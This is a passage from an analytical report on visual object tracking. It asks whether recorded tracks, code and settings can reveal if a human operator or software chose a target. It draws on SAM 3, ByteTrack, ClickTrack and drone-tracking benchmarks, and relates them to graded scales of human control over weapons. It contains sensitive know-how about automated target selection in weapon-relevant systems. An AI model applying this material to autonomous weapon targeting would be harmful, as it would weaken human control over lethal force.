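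An automatic track may also start sooner, because the rule can act in the first frame in which a candidate clears the threshold, whereas an operator needs time to notice the car and move the mouse. By then the car has moved and the light may have changed, so the template will show a slightly different view. Someone with a recording of the whole scene could compare the start of the track with the moment the car first became detectable. A long delay would suggest that an operator started the track, but an automatic rule switched on late would produce the same delay.

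Even two runs on the same camera feed can process different frames, because Ultralytics' package drops old frames from a live stream by default if the program falls behind. S is then no longer the same. The package can also calculate with 16-bit or 32-bit numbers, and rounding may move a score from just above a threshold to just below it. In the Ultralytics lesson, ByteTrack found 32 people both when the program received the clip as a file and when it received the frames one by one. This suggests that results are repeatable, but the lesson compares only the number of people, not the boxes.

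Another complication is that the seed may come with more information than a box. A detector's candidate has a score and a class, and trackers can use both. Some of Ultralytics' trackers, for example, have an option to combine the confidence score with the overlap when they match boxes. A bare click has neither a score nor a class, so the programmer has to decide what to put in their place. The formula then becomes

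b = T(S, b₀, c₀)

where c₀ stands for the score, class and anything else that accompanies the box. If the program gave every clicked seed a score of exactly 1, the tracker might behave slightly differently after a click than after an automatic start. A stored copy of c₀ would then be better evidence of the mode than the boxes.

Finally, people may intervene after tracking starts. *Interactive Tracking* (Huang, 2026) presents a set of test videos in which users give instructions during tracking, for instance when something hides the object or its appearance changes suddenly. In such a system, the seed no longer determines the whole track. An operator could correct a track that the software started, or approve it by leaving it alone, and the single formula with b₀ would describe neither case.

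### When every object already has a track

The account so far assumes that the tracker starts when somebody or something chooses an object. With a matching tracker, as at the junction with forty cars, the tracks usually come first and the choice second. If M is the tracker, the process is

B = M(S)

b = Bₖ

where B is the set of all tracks in the video and k is the ID of the chosen one. The tracker doesn't use k at all. As long as the choice does not feed back into the tracker or the camera, the boxes for the white car are the same whether an operator picks it, a rule picks it or nobody does.

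*interactive_tracker.py* is a short example program from Ultralytics, which dates it to April 2025 and describes it as a tool for interactive demonstrations. In every frame, the program detects objects and updates all the tracks with ByteTrack. When the user clicks, it finds the smallest current box that contains the cursor and stores that box's track ID in a variable called `selected_object_id`. From then on, it draws the selected object with a solid box and lines to the edges of the image, and every other object with a dashed box.

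After the click, the program prints a message that tracking has started, which is slightly misleading because ByteTrack may already have been following the car for a minute. When the user presses a key to cancel, the program empties the variable and reports a reset, but the tracks continue. Someone examining such a program's records would need to distinguish the first frame of a track from the moment of selection. The first frame shows when the detector's score was high enough, not when anyone became interested in the car.

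The solid box in the saved video shows which object the program had selected, but the video does not show how that object's ID got into the variable. If a different version of the program filled the variable with the ID of the highest-scoring track, the drawing code would produce the same lines and the same label. In this design, operator designation and autonomous selection differ only in which part of the program writes the ID. To establish which modes the program has, an examiner would have to find all the code that can write to that variable.

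Ultralytics explains that its standard model files contain the detector's weights (the numbers learned in training), and that the program creates the tracker only when it runs. The files therefore contain neither the tracker nor the rule for choosing a track. Someone with only the weights could find out what kinds of object the detector recognises, but would need the rest of the software to learn whether a person has to click.

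### Models that accept a click or a category name

In the programs above, the detector and the tracker are separate pieces of software, so one could at least check whether a click-based system contained a detector. Newer models combine the two. Meta's Segment Anything Models (SAM) produce a mask, which marks the exact pixels that belong to an object. SAM 2 can follow an object through a video after a user marks it with a click, a box or a mask. SAM 3 (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) also accepts a short noun phrase such as "yellow school bus". It finds every matching object in the video, outlines each one and gives it an ID.

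*The SAM2-to-SAM3 Gap in the Segment Anything Model Family* (2025) describes this as a change from a spatial problem to one of meaning. SAM 2 needs a person to show it where the object is, while SAM 3 searches the image for whatever fits the words. Under paragraph 25, typing "yellow school bus" would therefore count like setting a class filter rather than clicking on one particular bus. The same network handles both typed words and clicks.

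SAM 3 returns every matching object, such as all three yellow school buses in a frame, and a person or a further rule has to pick one. With a matching tracker, too, the choice comes after the tracks exist. A copy of SAM 3 in a system therefore shows that the system can find objects by category, which is one part of autonomous selection. It reveals little about the developer's intentions, because the model includes this ability whether or not the developer wants it, and the developer might have installed SAM 3 only for its click-based selection.

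In SAM 3, a box that a person draws around one dog can be used in two ways. As a visual prompt, it makes the software follow that dog. As an "image exemplar", it makes the software look for everything that resembles the example, in this case all the dogs. The first use is operator designation, and the second is closer to typing "dog". A record containing only the box's coordinates and a note that a person drew it would not show which way the box was used.

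SAM 3 also complicates the identical-seed argument, because the category name stays active after the start. Carion and colleagues describe the processing of each frame with three steps, which in simplified form are

M̂ₜ = propagate(Mₜ₋₁)

Oₜ = detect(Iₜ, P)

Mₜ = match_and_update(M̂ₜ, Oₜ)

The tracker first carries the masks from the previous frame, Mₜ₋₁, forward to the current one. The detector then searches the current frame, Iₜ, for objects that fit the prompt P. The last step matches masks that overlap between the two sets and starts new tracks for detected objects that match nothing. Because the detector uses P on every frame, the track depends on the prompt as well as on the video and the first mask.

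The detector can also replace the tracker's result. By default, SAM 3 checks every 16th frame for a detection that overlaps the tracked object with an IoU of at least 0.8. If the detection and the track both have scores above 0.8, the tracker restarts from the detector's mask. Another check restarts the tracker when its box has drifted too far from the best-matching detection. Carion and colleagues added these corrections because a tracker can lose an object behind an obstacle or confuse it with a similar one nearby.

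Suppose an operator clicks on the white car without entering a category name, and SAM 3 follows it in the style of SAM 2. In another run, without the operator, the program searches for "car" and a rule picks the white one. Even if both runs begin with the same mask, the detector may correct the second but not the first, so later masks can differ. Someone with the video and the same version of the model could try both and see which result better fits the recorded track.

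A good fit would show whether a category name was active, but an operator could also have typed "car" and then clicked on one of the results. That track would receive the same corrections as the automatic one, so the two could again be identical. The test can therefore rule out a click with no category name, but it cannot distinguish an operator's choice from an automatic one made from the same list.

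The model's memory is of limited help in telling whether an operator or the software selected the object. To recognise an object later, the tracker keeps features from recent frames and from what Carion and colleagues call conditioning frames, where the object was "first detected or user-prompted". Both kinds of start create the same kind of entry. A particular program may well store a label that distinguishes them, but the tracker does not need one to work.

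Software can also supply the prompts that a designer meant for people. When Carion and colleagues began collecting training images for SAM 3, they gave noun phrases to a separate detector and used its boxes to prompt SAM 2, which drew the outlines. Human checkers then accepted or rejected the results. SAM 2 could not find objects by name, but it could outline the ones the detector found without any clicks, so its click interface did not guarantee that a person had pointed at anything.

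Speed currently limits where these models can run. Meta's *SAM 3.1* (2026) reports that the March 2026 update follows up to 16 objects in one pass and doubles the speed on videos with a moderate number of objects, from 16 to 32 frames a second on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre processor. A small battery-powered device is more likely to carry a light detector and a separate tracker, which an examiner can still inspect separately.

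The written prompts are limited too. SAM 3 handles short phrases such as "a hardcover book" but not a description that picks out one book by its position on a shelf. According to Meta, combining SAM 3 with a language model allows more complex descriptions. An operator might then type a description that fits only one car in view, and the software would find that car without a click.

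## Arrangements between a free click and automatic selection

An operator who types a description that fits only one car has chosen that car, even though the software found it. A person and a program can also share the work of selection in other ways. The six arrangements below are ordered by how much they leave to the person, from most to least. All use the earlier control-room frame, with its threshold of 0.5 and cars-only filter.

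### Six ways to divide the choice

With a free click, the operator can click anywhere in the image, including on the half-hidden car, a pram or a manhole cover. The software has not yet restricted which objects can be selected, and only has to turn the point into a box.

A snapped click feels the same to the operator as a free click, but the software moves it to the nearest detector box and uses that box as the seed. A click can therefore select only objects that the detector has found at its current settings. If the operator clicks on the half-hidden car at (350, 262), which the threshold has removed, the nearest remaining box is the white car's, 62 pixels to the right. Unless the programmer has set a maximum distance, the track will start on the white car. When a click falls between two cars, a few pixels can determine which one is selected. A click at 535 pixels across is 27 pixels from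 the white car and 25 from the grey one, so the grey car becomes the seed.

In the third arrangement, the software draws its boxes on the screen and the operator picks one. The operator can choose only between the white car and the grey car, since the software has boxed no others. The boxes are visible, so the operator can at least notice that the half-hidden car has none.

The software may instead choose the white car, draw a single box around it, and let the operator approve or refuse tracking. If the software then proposes the grey car after a refusal, the operator can keep refusing until the right car comes up, which is a slow way of choosing from a list. If a refusal ends the process, the operator cannot select the grey car at all.

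When the operator has time to veto, the software selects the white car and starts the track unless the operator cancels within, say, five seconds. The operator decides only whether to step in, and the same track starts whether they agree, hesitate for six seconds or have left the room.

In the last arrangement, the software uses the top candidate as the seed without any human step. Before that, a person has set the threshold and class filter and decided when to switch the system on.

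### The plate or the car

Even after a free click, the software must determine which object to track. A click on a licence plate may mean the plate or the car, which is why Wang and colleagues let operators add a category word. This ambiguity only slightly weakens the claim that the operator chose the target, because the plate and the car move together and the operator can correct the box. A click on a passenger in a bus window is a bigger problem, because the software may follow either the passenger or the bus, and they separate when the passenger gets off.

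Programs often use a fixed rule about size to decide what a click selects. From one click, Meta's original Segment Anything Model can return a small, a medium and a large outline as well as a default one. Wang and colleagues tested these on COCO, a standard collection of labelled everyday photographs, and measured the average overlap (IoU) between the resulting box and the true one. The default outline scored 48.4%, the small one 35.4%, the medium one 49.8% and the large one 46.5%, so no fixed size worked well. Their own module, which can use the added word, raised the overlap to 72.9%. These scores are based on the assumption that a person would have meant the object COCO's annotators outlined, so some reasonable readings of a click may be counted as errors.

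A click can also arrive late. The white car moves 3 pixels per frame, or 75 pixels a second at 25 frames a second. If the operator aims at its centre and clicks 0.7 seconds late, the click lands about 52 pixels behind the centre. The car extends only 48 pixels on each side of its centre, so the click falls on the road or on whatever is following. A program that corrects for the delay will usually select the right car, but it replaces the operator's point with its own estimate.

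### A published scale of human control

In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018), the roboticist Noel Sharkey graded human control of weapons in a similar way, using a five-level scale adapted from research on how people supervise machines. He wrote it as chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who campaign for limits on such weapons. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, adopted the scale with small changes, mainly to levels 4 and 5, but drew different conclusions from it.

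| Level | Division of work | Nearest tracking arrangement | Sharkey's view | Amoroso and Tamburrini's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Person selects the target and starts the attack | Free click | Ideal | Normal requirement |
| 2 | Program lists targets, person chooses | Choice among boxes | Acceptable if the person really deliberates | Normal requirement |
| 3 | Program selects, person must approve | Approval of one box | Unacceptable | Exception, for planned targets or places without civilians |
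| 4 | Program selects, person can stop it | Time to veto | Unacceptable | Exception, for defending occupied sites or vehicles |
| 5 | Program selects and attacks | No human step | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |

The snapped click falls between levels 1 and 2, because the operator points freely, as at level 1, but can select only objects the detector has listed, as at level 2. A setting can also move a system to another level without any change to the screen or the buttons. For example, raising the confidence threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 removes the grey car, which scored 0.88, from the list. The operator then has only one box to choose, so the system is in practice at level 3.

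What counts as Level 1 also depends on whose wording one uses. Sharkey's 2018 version requires that a person "deliberates about a target", whereas Amoroso and Tamburrini ask that a person "engages with and selects" it. *Losing control of our humanity*, published by ICIP, a Catalan peace research institute, has nearly the same wording as theirs. A free click made in half a second meets Amoroso and Tamburrini's wording more easily than Sharkey's, although the software is identical. At Level 4, Sharkey's human has "restricted time to veto", while Amoroso and Tamburrini describe a supervisor who can override the program and abort the attack, and mention no time limit.

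A more basic difficulty is that the scale grades attacks, and a seed only starts a track. Software might take the top candidate as its seed, and an operator might then watch the track for ten minutes before deciding whether to attack. The software selected the seed autonomously, but the attack would be at level 3, or higher if the operator had other tracks to choose from. The scale also assigns one level to the whole process, although the division of work can change after the track has started.

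### When the tracker loses the car

Re-acquisition means finding an object again after the tracker has lost it, for instance because a lorry has driven between the camera and the white car. While the track stays open, the tracker searches near the car's last or predicted position or, in some designs, uses a detector to search the whole frame. It compares each candidate with what it has stored about the car, such as its position, class and appearance, and adds the best one to the track if it matches well enough.

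That last step closely resembles autonomous selection. The software ranks candidates and takes the top one, but it ranks them by their resemblance to the lost object instead of by the detector's confidence.

Suppose the left edge of the white car's box was at pixel 418 when the lorry hid it. After 25 frames at 3 pixels per frame, the tracker predicts it at 493. But the car braked behind the lorry and is only at 438, while a second white car of the same size has overtaken it and is at 490. If the two boxes are at the same height in the image, the predicted box has an IoU of 0.94 with the second car's box and 0.27 with the first car's. A tracker that matches by position picks the second car and normally keeps the old track ID, even though the operator clicked on the first car. A tracker that also compares appearance would have trouble here too, since both cars are white.

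How long a tracker waits for a lost object to reappear also matters, because a longer wait recovers more objects but gives look-alikes more time to turn up. *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Anti-UAV Detection via Evidential Fusion and Conflict-Discounted Belief Aggregation* (Suttorp, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) found that drones in the test videos it analysed went missing for a median of 28 frames at a time, close to ByteTrack's default limit of 30.

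*SOI is the Root of All Evil* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested how much look-alikes hurt four leading trackers on LaSOT, a benchmark whose test set contains 280 long videos. Whenever a tracker's box strayed from the target, the researchers greyed out the other regions that the tracker rated highly in the next frame. The trackers' scores, which measure how well their boxes overlap the true ones on a scale of 0 to 100, rose by between 2.31 and 4.35 points. OSTrack's score rose from 70.33 to 74.68. When the researchers removed the masks, the trackers soon drifted off the target again.

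The procedure also picked out more than 12,000 frames, about 2% of the total, in which most of the four trackers did not clearly separate the target from similar objects. It usually skips the next 29 frames after each one it keeps, so the true share is probably higher. In 43.5% of the videos, it found more than 15 such frames. The scores measure overlap and can't be used to count the tracks that finished on the wrong object, because a tracker can also lose points by drawing a loose box around the right one.

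*DiDi*, the dataset introduced in *Distractor-Aware Memory-Based Visual Object Tracking* (2025), tests the same problem. A largely automatic procedure picked its 180 videos, which average 1,500 frames, because something in them closely resembles the target. *SENTRY* (2026) adds a validation step to existing trackers and reports smoother recovery after short occlusions, with the largest gains for the trackers SAMURAI and DAM4SAM. Better trackers should mistake one white car for another less often, but the software may have no way to distinguish two cars of the same model and colour.

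If the program loses the car and tries to re-acquire it by itself, a track that began at level 1 may continue on an object that the software picked without anyone's approval. For a weapon, the click would then no longer guarantee that a person had determined the "specific target" in the sense of the UN text. A designer can avoid this by making the program stop when it loses the car and wait for another click.

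### How often people accept a machine's suggestion

Approval and veto are useful only if people sometimes disagree with the machine, and experiments have produced very different estimates of how often they do. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed participants eight images for 650 milliseconds each, with symbols marking them as enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. They could then change their answer, and had to decide whether to fire a simulated missile.

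In the laboratory experiment, the 135 participants reversed their identifications in 58.3% of the cases where the robot disagreed. In an online version with 423 people, they did so in 67.3% of such cases. First answers in the laboratory were right 72.1% of the time, but final answers were right only 53.8% of the time when the robot disagreed.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, found much less deference. They asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to decide from three visible features whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, and compared them with 702 university-educated members of the public aged 25 or under, from nine countries. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds for each aircraft. They then received a suggestion, described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could revise their answer. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets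 switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated these rates at 8.3% and 18.2% when the AI's advice was wrong.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. The cadets' figure is based on 516 trials, about as many as one would expect if the count included every easier round with AI advice, whether or not the advice contradicted the first answer. In many of the "rejections", therefore, people probably already had the right answer and kept it.

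The gap between the two studies probably has a lot to do with whether participants could check the advice. Kahn's participants could compare an aircraft with a guide, whereas Holbrook's had only a fading memory of a symbol. In both of Holbrook's experiments, people who changed their minds had been less sure of their first answer. An operator looking at a box on a screen is in between, because they can easily check that the box contains a white car but would find it much harder to check who is driving it.

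In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people pairs of photographs for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and asked whether each pair showed the same person. A simulated face recognition system that was right 92.3% of the time then gave its answer. People changed their decision in 17.7% of trials after a 2-second view and 14.8% after a 10-second view. When the system was wrong, accuracy fell in all three conditions, but not significantly more under greater time pressure. Each condition had only two system errors, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

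These findings don't apply directly to a single click. In all three studies, people gave their own answer before they saw the machine's, so the results measure how often people change their minds. An operator who sees a box around the white car before choosing a target might accept the suggestion more often. Earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite also found more errors of this kind when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied, and a good detector is right most of the time. However, Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task does not resemble military procedure, and they recommend testing people with relevant expertise. A free click involves no suggestion to accept, so the studies are most relevant to approval and veto.

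### Is approval still selection?

People who regard approval as human selection can point out that nothing happens until the operator agrees, and that the operator sees the particular vehicle and can refuse it. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept approval for targets that people chose when they planned an attack, where the operator only has to confirm that nothing has changed. They would also allow it in places such as deserts or the high seas if no civilians are there, because a person can still check whether, for example, the people targeted are out of the fight.

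Sharkey disagrees, citing an experiment by M. L. Cummings with an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight. Operators who approved the computer's recommendations were significantly less accurate when those recommendations were wrong. Sharkey is also wary of ranked lists at level 2, since a hurried operator may just take the first entry. Amoroso and Tamburrini themselves cite an example from Article 36, a British campaign group, of a person "simply pressing a 'fire' button in response to indications from a computer". ICIP similarly complains that "in the loop" could mean nothing more than pressing a button, in which case the operator's approval would not really select the target.

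Whether an operator who approves the software's proposal has selected the target depends largely on what they would have done with a different proposal. Suppose the police are looking for a stolen white car. An operator who knows this and one told only to "follow a car" press the same button to approve a proposal. The first will approve the white car and refuse a grey one, and so has selected the target even though the software drew the box. The second might approve either, in which case the software's rule determined which car to follow and the operator decided only whether to follow one.

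## Benchmark experiments that change how the track starts

An operator's click and an automatic rule lead to different tracks only when they select different objects or produce different boxes around the same one. Several experiments show how often that happens, although they were designed to find good ways to start a tracker, not to tell the two modes apart. The most useful ones keep the tracker and the videos the same and change only the starting box.

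### One tracker, seven seeds

The ClickTrack study comes closest to a controlled test. Wang and colleagues ran one tracker, STARK-ST50, on LaSOT's test videos, which average 2,448 frames. LaSOT supplies the true box of one object in each video. They started the tracker from a detector's top candidate, from the detector's box that contained a point on the object, or from a box that other software built around the point.

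These experiments compared results by success score. For each frame, a program measures the overlap (IoU) between the tracker's box and the true one. It then calculates the share of frames in which the overlap reaches a threshold, and averages that share over all thresholds from 0 to 1. *Detector-Augmented SAMURAI for Long-Duration Drone Tracking* (Lenhard, Weinmann and colleagues, 2026) describes this calculation with thresholds in steps of 0.01. The result is almost the same as the average overlap over all frames. If a tracker's box has an overlap of 0.8 in half of the frames and misses the object in the rest, the tracker scores 40 out of 100. A tracker that follows the wrong car perfectly for the whole video scores close to zero.

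Computer-generated points replaced an operator's clicks. To train their own click software, Wang and colleagues drew random points from an ellipse inside the true box, with half-widths equal to a quarter of the box's width and height. In the white car's 96-by-60-pixel box, the points would lie within 24 pixels of the centre horizontally and 15 vertically, an area about a fifth the size of the box. The paper is less clear about how the researchers placed the test points. When they repeated the test with new random points, the best score stayed between 64.90 and 65.03. Real operators would probably do worse, because some of their clicks on moving cars would land on the road.

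| Source of the seed | Success score |
|---|---|
| YOLO detector's top candidate | 32.9 |
| YOLO box that contains the point | 45.7 |
| Top candidate of GLIP, a detector that accepts a category name | 51.6 |
| GLIP box that contains the point | 58.5 |
| Box built around the point by SAM-B, a small version of Segment Anything | 60.1 |
| Box built around the point by Wang and colleagues' software | 62.4 |
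| The same software with a category word added | 65.0 |

The first two rows use the same tracker, videos and YOLO boxes, and differ only in how a box is chosen. Choosing with a point raises the score by 12.8 points. With GLIP the gain is 6.9 points, probably because GLIP is already given the name of the target's category, which filters out many wrong objects before the choice.

Comparing the first row with the last would exaggerate the effect of the choice of object. YOLO sometimes produces no box for the object, whereas software that builds a box around the point doesn't need one from YOLO. The boxes also differ in how well they fit, and the gain from 60.1 to 65.0 at the bottom of the table comes from turning the same kind of point into a better box. Wang and colleagues describe their results as close to those from precise first boxes, but they list no LaSOT score for a perfect first box.

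### How much of the gap is box fit?

A poor first box can affect the whole track, even when the tracker updates its record of the object as it goes. Wang and colleagues tested two such trackers, MixFormer and PrDiMP, giving them only a point to start from. Depending on which software turned the point into a box, MixFormer scored between 58.2 and 63.3, and PrDiMP between 50.7 and 54.9.

Results from the same click can vary even more when software has to guess how large an object the operator meant. In another test, Wang and colleagues gave first outlines to UNINEXT, a program that follows an object's exact shape through a video. On the DAVIS 2017 validation videos, UNINEXT scored 74.5 when it started from a perfect outline. When it started from outlines that Segment Anything made from a single point, it scored 60.4 with the large outline and 28.1 with the small one. On YouTube-VOS, a larger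 collection, it scored higher with the medium outline (54.9) than with the large one (45.1).

These scores combine overlap with edge accuracy, so they are on a different scale from LaSOT's. Even so, two interpretations of the same click differed by 32 points, so an operator can choose the right object and still get a bad track. A low score is therefore not a reliable sign of automatic selection.

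### A difference in choice

If the makers of a benchmark had chosen the grey car in the control-room video as the target, a tracker that started on the top candidate, the white car, would score almost nothing, however well it followed that car. The same tracker would score high if it started from a click on the grey car. Apart from box fit, the score gap between starting from the top candidate and starting from a point therefore measures how often the software picks the object the test designers chose. It doesn't show that operator-started tracks are better.

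The gap should shrink where there is only one sensible object to choose, and Lenhard and colleagues found this when they tested SAMURAI, a tracker built on Meta's SAM 2, on 20 public videos that each show one drone. They started the tracker with either the true box or the first box from a detector trained to find drones. The average success score was 66.3 with the true box and 61.4 with the detector's.

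One video accounts for about four fifths of that difference. In it, the detector marked a car mirror as the drone, and the score fell from 80.7 to 1.0 because the tracker never recovered. In the other 19 videos, the average gap was less than 1 point. The tracker did almost equally well from either seed unless the detector picked the wrong object. The overall average alone could be misread as showing that starting from a detector made tracking slightly worse in every video.

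Lenhard and colleagues also recorded four longer videos, in two sets of two. In one set, tracking scored 34.3 when started from the detector's box and 24.2 when started from the true box. In the other, the scores were nearly equal. With so few videos, the difference could easily be chance, but it shows that a hand-drawn box is not always the better seed.

The researchers then let the detector correct the tracker throughout the video. This raised the average score on the public videos to 72.5, above the score from a perfect first box. In the video with the car mirror, the score rose from 1.0 to 69.9. When a detector can replace the tracker's box, the later boxes depend less on the seed, so they reveal less about how the track started.

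### The Anti-UAV Challenge

The Anti-UAV Challenge is a competition to track drones (unmanned aerial vehicles, or UAVs) in thermal infrared video. Since 2023 it has had two contests for tracking a single drone. In the first, the software receives a box around the drone in the first frame. In the second, it receives no box, and the drone may not be in view at the start.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2023) give the results of that year's competition in *The 3rd Anti-UAV Workshop & Challenge*. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025) took part in the fourth competition and report its results in *A Simple Detector with Frame Dynamics is a Strong Tracker*. The scores below are out of 100.

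| Year | Best score, first box given | Best score, no box given | Winner of the first contest in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 70.0 | 61.1 | 70.0 and 57.0 |
| 2025 | 73.23 | 66.76 | 73.23 and 57.12 |

The gaps of 6 to 16 points between the two contests may not be due to the starting box alone, because the contests use different test videos. In 2023 each had 200, with no overlap. Peng and colleagues split the training videos into four groups and tested versions of the same detector on each. Its average detection score ranged from 60.3 to 83.4 between groups, which shows how much the choice of videos can matter. That score is a different measure from the competition's, but the range is wider than any of the gaps in the table. *CST Anti-UAV* (2025) reports that the best of 20 single-object trackers reached only 35.92% on a deliberately difficult set of 220 drone videos.

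The scoring also penalises a slow start. According to Zhao and colleagues, software earns the overlap for each frame in which the drone is visible, and full credit for reporting correctly that it is absent. The program then subtracts

0.2 × m^0.3

where m is the share of the frames showing the drone in which the software reports nothing. Suppose that a drone is visible for 1,000 frames, and the software takes 10 frames to find it but then follows it perfectly. It loses 1 point for the missing overlap and another 5 through the penalty, even though it chose the right object. Software that receives the first box has no such delay.

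Peng and colleagues' winning entry makes the comparison even harder to interpret. They ran several detectors on every frame, combined the results and took the box with the highest confidence. Even in the contest that supplied a first box, they used that box only for a backup tracker, which took over when the detectors' result was too far from the expected position. The best score in that contest therefore came largely from software that selected the target again in every frame.

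This works because each video has only one drone to follow, so the software doesn't need to know which drone a person would prefer. The wrong candidates are things such as birds, kites and patches of background noise. The competition measures whether software can find the target without help, but it provides little evidence about what happens when several objects of the right type are in view, as at a busy road junction.

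There doesn't seem to have been a 2026 edition of the Anti-UAV challenge. *Edge-Aware Thermal Infrared UAV Swarm Tracking* (July 2026) still cites the 2025 edition, and a year without one would not be unusual, since the earlier ones took place in 2020, 2021 and 2023 (Anti-UAV Workshop, 2025). The 2025 edition added a contest with up to about 30 drones in view, but the aim is to follow all of them, so the software doesn't have to choose one.

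### How much did a perfect first box help in 2020?

TAO was an early test of whether a first box from a user improves tracking over time. Dave and colleagues compared six user-initialized trackers, which received a perfect first box for every object, with SORT, which links a detector's boxes. They gave both kinds of tracker the correct class so that differences in classification would not affect the comparison. They counted a track as correct only if it overlapped the true one by more than half, measured over its whole length.

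SORT scored 30.2. When the six other trackers started in the first frame where the object appeared, the best of them, DiMP, scored 33.2, and three scored lower than SORT. When they started from the frame with the largest view of the object, the best score rose to 38.6. An operator watching a live camera could not start a tracker this way, because finding that frame requires the whole video in advance.

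Dave and colleagues concluded that a user's box helps for a short time after the start of a track but adds little over the longer term. When they accepted an overlap of only 0.1, DiMP scored 71.0 and SORT 36.9. Over time, the result depends more on how well the tracker copes with obstacles and changes in appearance, which is the same in both modes if they use the same tracker.

Trackers that start from a box have improved since then. On the 20 public drone videos, SAMURAI scored 66.3 from a true first box, compared with 57.8 for both DiMP and ATOM, the two best user-initialized trackers in TAO. Detectors have improved too, and models such as SAM 3 can find objects from a short phrase. TAO's narrow margin may therefore not hold for current systems.

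Suttorp and colleagues note that drone-tracking benchmarks used to assume the target was present in the first frame, while newer ones, such as AntiUAV600, provide no starting target. In their preliminary tests, detection alone matched or beat detection combined with tracking. Like Peng and colleagues' result, this suggests that software may not need a traditional seed when there is only one object to find. It still needs a way to decide which object matters when there are several.

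### What a single track can show

The ClickTrack scores give a rough estimate of how often the top candidate matches a person's choice, here that of the benchmark's makers. If a track on the wrong object scores zero and the point always leads to the right box, the rate is roughly the score with the top candidate divided by the score with the point. This gives 72% for YOLO (32.9/45.7) and 88% for GLIP (51.6/58.5). Both estimates are probably a little high, because a track on the wrong object may sometimes overlap the right one, and because the top candidate is more likely to be right in videos that are easy to track.

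If this share is q, a track on the top candidate multiplies the odds in favour of the automatic rule by 1/q. In the earlier example with two cars, q was one half, so the odds doubled. An investigator who initially thought the two modes equally likely would move from 50% to 53% in favour of automatic selection with GLIP's figure, and to 58% with YOLO's. Neither is nearly enough to identify the mode in one case, although the benchmark gaps of 7 and 13 points are large by the standards of tracking research.

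### Could many tracks reveal the mode?

If n independent tracks all start on the top candidate, they multiply the odds by

1/qⁿ

An investigator would need about 14 such tracks to reach odds of 100 to 1 using YOLO's figure, about 37 using GLIP's, and about 90 if an operator's choices matched the top candidate 95% of the time.

The right value of q depends on what the operator was trying to do. People making a benchmark tend to pick a clip because it shows a particular object clearly, whereas an operator looking for a stolen car has no reason to prefer the clearest one. People can also choose differently when given the same instructions. When Dave and colleagues had 50 TAO videos labelled again, only 177 of the 310 new tracks (57%) matched an object from the first round. This figure can't be used as q because the annotators were labelling up to ten moving objects in each video, but it suggests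 that human choices vary enough to make a pattern worth looking for.

The calculation also treats the tracks as independent, which they may not be. One operator following similar traffic for an hour might click on the nearest car every time, and the nearest car might usually be the top candidate. The 37 tracks would then contain much less evidence than the formula suggests. The pattern of choices also would not show whether an operator had approved them. If the software proposes the top candidate and starts a track only when the operator agrees, every recorded track begins on the top candidate, just as it would with no operator.

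The delay between an object's appearance and the start of its track might provide separate evidence of whether an operator selected it. Wang and colleagues' software turns a point into a box in about 0.03 seconds, less than one frame at 25 frames a second, so almost all of the delay before a click-started track would come from the operator. If track after track began within a frame or two of the detector first finding the object, that would be hard to explain by clicking. This test would not work with a tracker that already follows everything in view, because its tracks start whether or not anyone selects them.

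Box fit is most promising for hand-drawn seeds. Wang and colleagues simulated operators who either drew a box or clicked a point on a moving object. They measured precision, which depends on the distance between the centres of the tracker's box and the true box. With one attempt per video, precision was 51.9 for drawn boxes and 65.4 for points. With several attempts allowed, it was 54.8 and 68.4. Because the object moves while the operator draws, hand-drawn seeds should lag behind it on average across many tracks, whereas a detector's boxes should have no consistent lag.

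Box fit is less useful for clicks, since a program may use the detector's own box in both modes. Even careful people draw slightly different boxes. In the second round of TAO labelling, the matching tracks overlapped by 0.93 on average. The two seeds for the white car in the earlier example, one from a click and one from the detector, overlapped by 0.94. Comparing one such seed with the true outline would not show where it came from. If many seeds exactly matched the detector's boxes, that would show that the detector had supplied them, but an operator could still have chosen each one.

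None of these studies tested whether someone could tell from recorded tracks which had started with a click, and there may be no published test of this kind. It would be fairly simple to run one with traffic video. Operators would start some tracks and a rule would start others, using the same detector, tracker and camera. An examiner would then get the seeds, their timing and the candidate lists, but not the labels, and judge how the tracks had started. The researchers would count how often the examiner was right with one, ten and a hundred tracks.

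The test would need operators and cameras that the examiner had not already studied, since otherwise the examiner might learn to recognise one person's habits or one junction's traffic. The test would also need several kinds of task, because operators told to follow any car would choose differently from operators looking for a particular one, and a method that worked for the first group might fail for the second.

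## What an inspector could learn from thresholds, filters and flags

Recorded tracks seldom show whether a person or the software chose the object, so an investigator would rather read the software that produced them. Suppose a government lets an inspector read the code, detector weights and settings of a program like the one in the control room, but the inspector has no record of past tracks. Most of what the inspector finds will look the same whether or not a person picks the targets, because in both modes the software must find objects, shorten the list and follow one of them.

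### What each item does in the two modes

| Item | When an operator designates | When the software selects |
|---|---|---|
| Detector weights | Find the objects that the operator can click | Find the objects that the rule can pick |
| Confidence threshold | Keeps doubtful boxes off the screen | Keeps doubtful candidates from the rule |
| Class filter | Limits the boxes on offer to certain types | Limits the rule's choice to certain types |
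| Threshold for starting a new track | Determines which objects have a track to click | Determines which objects have a track to pick |
| Ranking rule | Orders the list, or settles which box a click meant | Picks the seed |
| Auto-lock flag | Off or absent | On, if the program has one |
| Path from detector to tracker without operator input | Idle or absent | Supplies the seed |

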